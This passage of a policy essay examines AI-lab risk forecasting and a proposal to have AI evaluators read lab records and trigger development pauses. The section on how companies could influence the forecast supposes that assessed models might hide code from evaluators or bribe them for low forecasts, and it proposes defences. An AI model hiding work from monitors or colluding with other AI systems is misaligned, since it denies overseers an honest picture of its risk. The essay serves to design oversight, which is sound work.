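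Companies also choose their own tiers, which makes their forecasts hard to compare. A company can make its forecast more reassuring by defining the next tier as something more extreme. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded 12 companies' policies against practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and found a median score of 18%.

The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), the office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, but has little control over the definitions companies use. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is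 less clear whether the office has the staff to challenge a company's forecast. When the European Commission published the code in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that nobody at the office had the job of following the frontier of AI development, and recommended a special foresight unit.

The code also lets companies use forecasts they have made together. In March 2026 a taskforce of signatories discussed pooling anonymous forecasts from across the industry. This could help because each company knows its own plans but not its rivals', and would be franker if it were anonymous. No decision seems to have followed. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), which describes the taskforce's July meeting, covers other safety topics, such as monitoring how people use models after release, but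 not pooled forecasts.

A pooled average could also understate the risk. Suppose five companies each forecast a 20% chance of reaching a dangerous tier within a year. The average is 20%, but if their progress is independent, the chance that at least one gets there is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The real figure would probably be lower because the same breakthroughs and setbacks affect all of them. Still, officials who want to know when the danger will first appear should ask companies to forecast when any company will reach the tier.

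### A pause that starts and ends with a forecast

In June 2026 Abaluck proposed letting AI systems make the forecasts. A government agency or its contractor would run several forecasting models, called evaluators, with read-only access to every leading laboratory's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would estimate the probability of specified disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming that current and planned research continued. A rule fixed in advance would combine the risks into one figure. If that figure rose above a set level, the natural response would be to pause frontier development while people conducted an extensive audit.

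Abaluck objects that ordinary tripwires may test capabilities that are poor proxies for danger, and may detect them only after some unmeasured capability has become dangerous. Evaluators could also consider evidence that no test covers, such as a planned training run or a change in how researchers use AI.

The pause would end once the forecast risk of resuming work had stayed low enough for a fixed period. The regulator would need to use the risk of resuming because the pause itself lowers the current risk. Suppose the limit is 1% and the risk is 3% if development continues but 0.5% during a pause. If the regulator looked only at the current risk, work would restart as soon as the pause began. The risk of resuming stays at 3% until something else changes, such as the quality of the safeguards. A company would therefore know what it had to improve, but the pause could last a very long time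 if nobody could produce convincing evidence that the risk had fallen.

Every forecast question in the proposal has five parts. The GPT-7 question discussed earlier is Abaluck's example for a disaster, but the format also works for events that are common enough to test the evaluators. Here is an invented question of that sort:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | A named company gives its researchers access to its next model by March 1, 2027 |
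| Outcome and its size | The model rewrites the training code of a specified small neural network so that training runs at least 100 times as fast |
| Deadline | June 1, 2027 |
| Scope | Any attempt on the company's own computers |
| The model's causal role | No person helps to write the new code |

Abaluck cites a similar test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made training about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person made it about four times as fast. Causation is much easier to establish here than for an epidemic, because the company's logs should record who wrote the code.

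### How good AI forecasters are

When Abaluck made the proposal, the best AI forecasters seemed to be about as accurate as the median member of the public, and worse than superforecasters. The evidence was from ForecastBench, a test introduced by Ezra Karger and colleagues in 2024, in which AI models answer a new set of questions about future events every two weeks. People had answered only one set, in July 2024, so Abaluck couldn't directly compare people with newer models.

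Abaluck used two older models to put the 2024 human scores and the newer AI scores on one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had answered the same questions as the people in 2024, and GPT-4.1 had answered the questions from 2025–26. In the six rounds that both models took, GPT-4.1's Brier score was better by about 0.015. Abaluck adjusted for that difference, though six rounds is a fairly small sample on which to base the adjustment.

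A regulator has to choose its evaluators before knowing which will do best, so Abaluck also scored the model anyone would have chosen from past results alone. This avoids giving credit to a model that was just lucky. The chosen models of 2025–26 still did better than the best ones from 2024 (p = 0.013).

Results since June are better for AI. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on Metaculus questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points in spring 2025. AFP reported that AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, and that no AI had previously won the contest, which is open to people and machines.

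Abaluck wants superforecasters to supplement the evaluators until the AI forecasts as well as the superforecasters do. On ordinary questions, it almost does. Inside information could make the evaluators more accurate than outside forecasters. In October 2026, for example, an outside forecaster might not have known that Anthropic had trained three unreleased models since July, but an evaluator reading the company's training records would have.

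Before regulators rely on the evaluators, Abaluck wants them to pass several tests:

- They should beat public forecasts of things such as release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models and changes in a company's value after a release.
- They should predict events closer to the danger, including how much AI speeds up the training of other models, how well it solves laboratory problems, and whether it can persuade people to buy something or take exercise.
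- With their inside information, they should outperform superforecasters and prediction markets on the same questions.

Researchers could run most of these tests within a year or so.

### Rare disasters are a different test

A good score on common events is little evidence of accuracy on rare ones. Suppose the true risk of a disaster is 0.2% and a forecaster puts it at 2%. By the formula given earlier, this tenfold error raises the expected Brier penalty by (0.02 − 0.002)², or about 0.0003. The gap between the two older models on ForecastBench was 0.015, about 46 times as large. A model could therefore rank first on the benchmark while overestimating every rare risk by a factor of ten.

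A regulator could test whether an evaluator exaggerates small risks by asking about a thousand unrelated events that the evaluator considers 2% likely. About 20 of them should happen. If only two do, the evaluator is exaggerating. The test would be useful, and AI can answer a thousand questions cheaply. But many rare events, such as large earthquakes in a given region, have long historical records, and an evaluator that uses those records well may still do badly on a disaster that has never happened.

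The pause rule also prevents the regulator from discovering some mistakes. A forecast above the limit stops the work, so the forecast becomes void and is never scored. An evaluator that often caused needless pauses would therefore get no bad scores for them.

One partial solution is to have the evaluators forecast something that can be observed even during a pause. For example, they could predict whether human auditors will find that a model can get round its safeguards. Consistently wrong predictions would be a reason to trust the evaluators less, although correct ones wouldn't prove that the 3% risk estimate was right.

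### How companies could influence the forecast

The simplest way for a company to keep its forecast low is to hide documents. Abaluck wants regular audits to check that the records are complete. Penalties for deliberate concealment would include large fines, criminal charges and the loss of permission to train frontier models.

Other methods are harder to punish. Staff might discuss alarming results in person and write nothing down. Managers could submit a modest research plan and expand it after getting a low forecast. A company might run its own forecasting model on its research notes and reword them until the predicted risk fell.

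Abaluck would make this last trick harder by hiding from laboratories which evaluators the regulator uses. That would help, but few companies make models good enough to be evaluators, so a laboratory could try several likely ones. Abaluck also suggests that companies give employees money to bet on internal prediction markets. The prices could reveal some of what employees know but haven't written down, if they believe their bets won't get them into trouble.

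The AI models under assessment might also interfere by hiding code from the evaluators or offering them something in return for a low forecast. Abaluck's main defences are to use evaluators from different makers and to raise an alarm if anyone detects communication between the evaluators and a laboratory's models. Abaluck doubts that evasion can be prevented entirely and wants the evaluators to allow for it in their forecasts. The evaluators' task would be especially hard if they were built on public models and had to assess a more capable, unreleased model.

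Protecting trade secrets would also make the forecasts harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic's rivals wouldn't let a copy of Claude read their code if Anthropic could learn anything from it. Evaluators would therefore run in a sealed environment, publish only probabilities, and give their explanations only to the regulator. The public might learn that the risk had risen from 0.5% to 3%, but not why. They would have to trust the regulator's judgement, much as they now have to trust METR's on the parts of its report that Anthropic redacted.

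### Who sets the level

Abaluck doesn't set a threshold for a pause, but says that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would clearly require immediate action and that even a modest risk might justify a shutdown. The proposal would have a government agency or its contractor run the system, because companies wouldn't bear most of the harm from a disaster.

Forecasters can't settle what probability should trigger a pause, because the threshold under the alarm rule, C/(C + M), depends on the cost of a false alarm (C) and the cost of a missed disaster (M). Suppose a pause costs society $500 billion and would prevent a disaster that kills a million people. If each life is worth $10 million, the disaster costs $10 trillion, and a pause is worthwhile if the probability of disaster is above about 5%. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people, the threshold falls to about 0.0006%.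 Counting future generations would lower it further. These figures assume that the pause would prevent the disaster, but it might only delay it.

No track record could show that an evaluator can distinguish 0.0006% from 0.006% for an unprecedented event. A pause triggered at that level would depend almost entirely on how evaluators treated their own uncertainty. A threshold of a few per cent is more practical, but people who think extinction is a serious possibility would consider it reckless.

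Whether a forecast exceeds a regulatory limit also depends on how separate risks are combined. Abaluck suggests that the headline figure might be the highest of the individual risks. With five independent risks of 0.9% each, the headline figure would be 0.9%, which is below a 1% limit, but the chance of at least one disaster would be 4.4%. A regulator using this rule would have to set a lower limit or add a separate one for the total. It would also need to prevent companies from splitting a risky project into several releases that each stay below the limit.

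A high forecast also doesn't show that a pause would help, which is why Abaluck concedes that forecasts of a policy's effects would be more useful. Suppose evaluators put the risk at 3% if work continues. If a pause would lower it to 0.5%, there is a good case for pausing. But if foreign companies would carry on and the risk would fall only to 2.9%, the same forecast would trigger a pause that achieved very little. Abaluck worries that forecasts of a policy's effects depend on its details. This objection is weaker once a high forecast has triggered a response and the regulator is choosing between, say, a three-month pause and better security, because the evaluators could then forecast the effects of those two options.

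### Fixed waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Dario Amodei outlined legislation for frontier laboratories that relies on assessments and fixed delays. The government could block risky training, and companies would have to assess their risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his proposal would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

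A fixed wait doesn't require anyone to agree on a probability, and companies can plan for it. Companies could still argue about what counts as a "much stronger" model, but they couldn't shorten the wait by making their research notes sound safer. But the wait is the same whether the new model is nearly harmless or very dangerous. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, which is too short for a safeguard that takes two years to build.

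Whoever had the power to block training would still have to decide which training is too risky. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports suggest that experts with good access can disagree about this. Asking for probabilities would make people state how large they think the risk is and let a later reviewer see whether their estimates had changed, though it wouldn't remove the disagreement.

The two approaches could work together. Both need access to the laboratories, and Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside them. A law could require a 60-day wait for every much stronger model, during which human and AI evaluators would read the company's records and forecast the risk of going ahead. The regulator could extend the wait if the forecast was too high, but not shorten it if the forecast was low. A company that deceived the evaluators would still have to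 wait 60 days, and a false alarm would only extend the wait until the regulator finished its audit.
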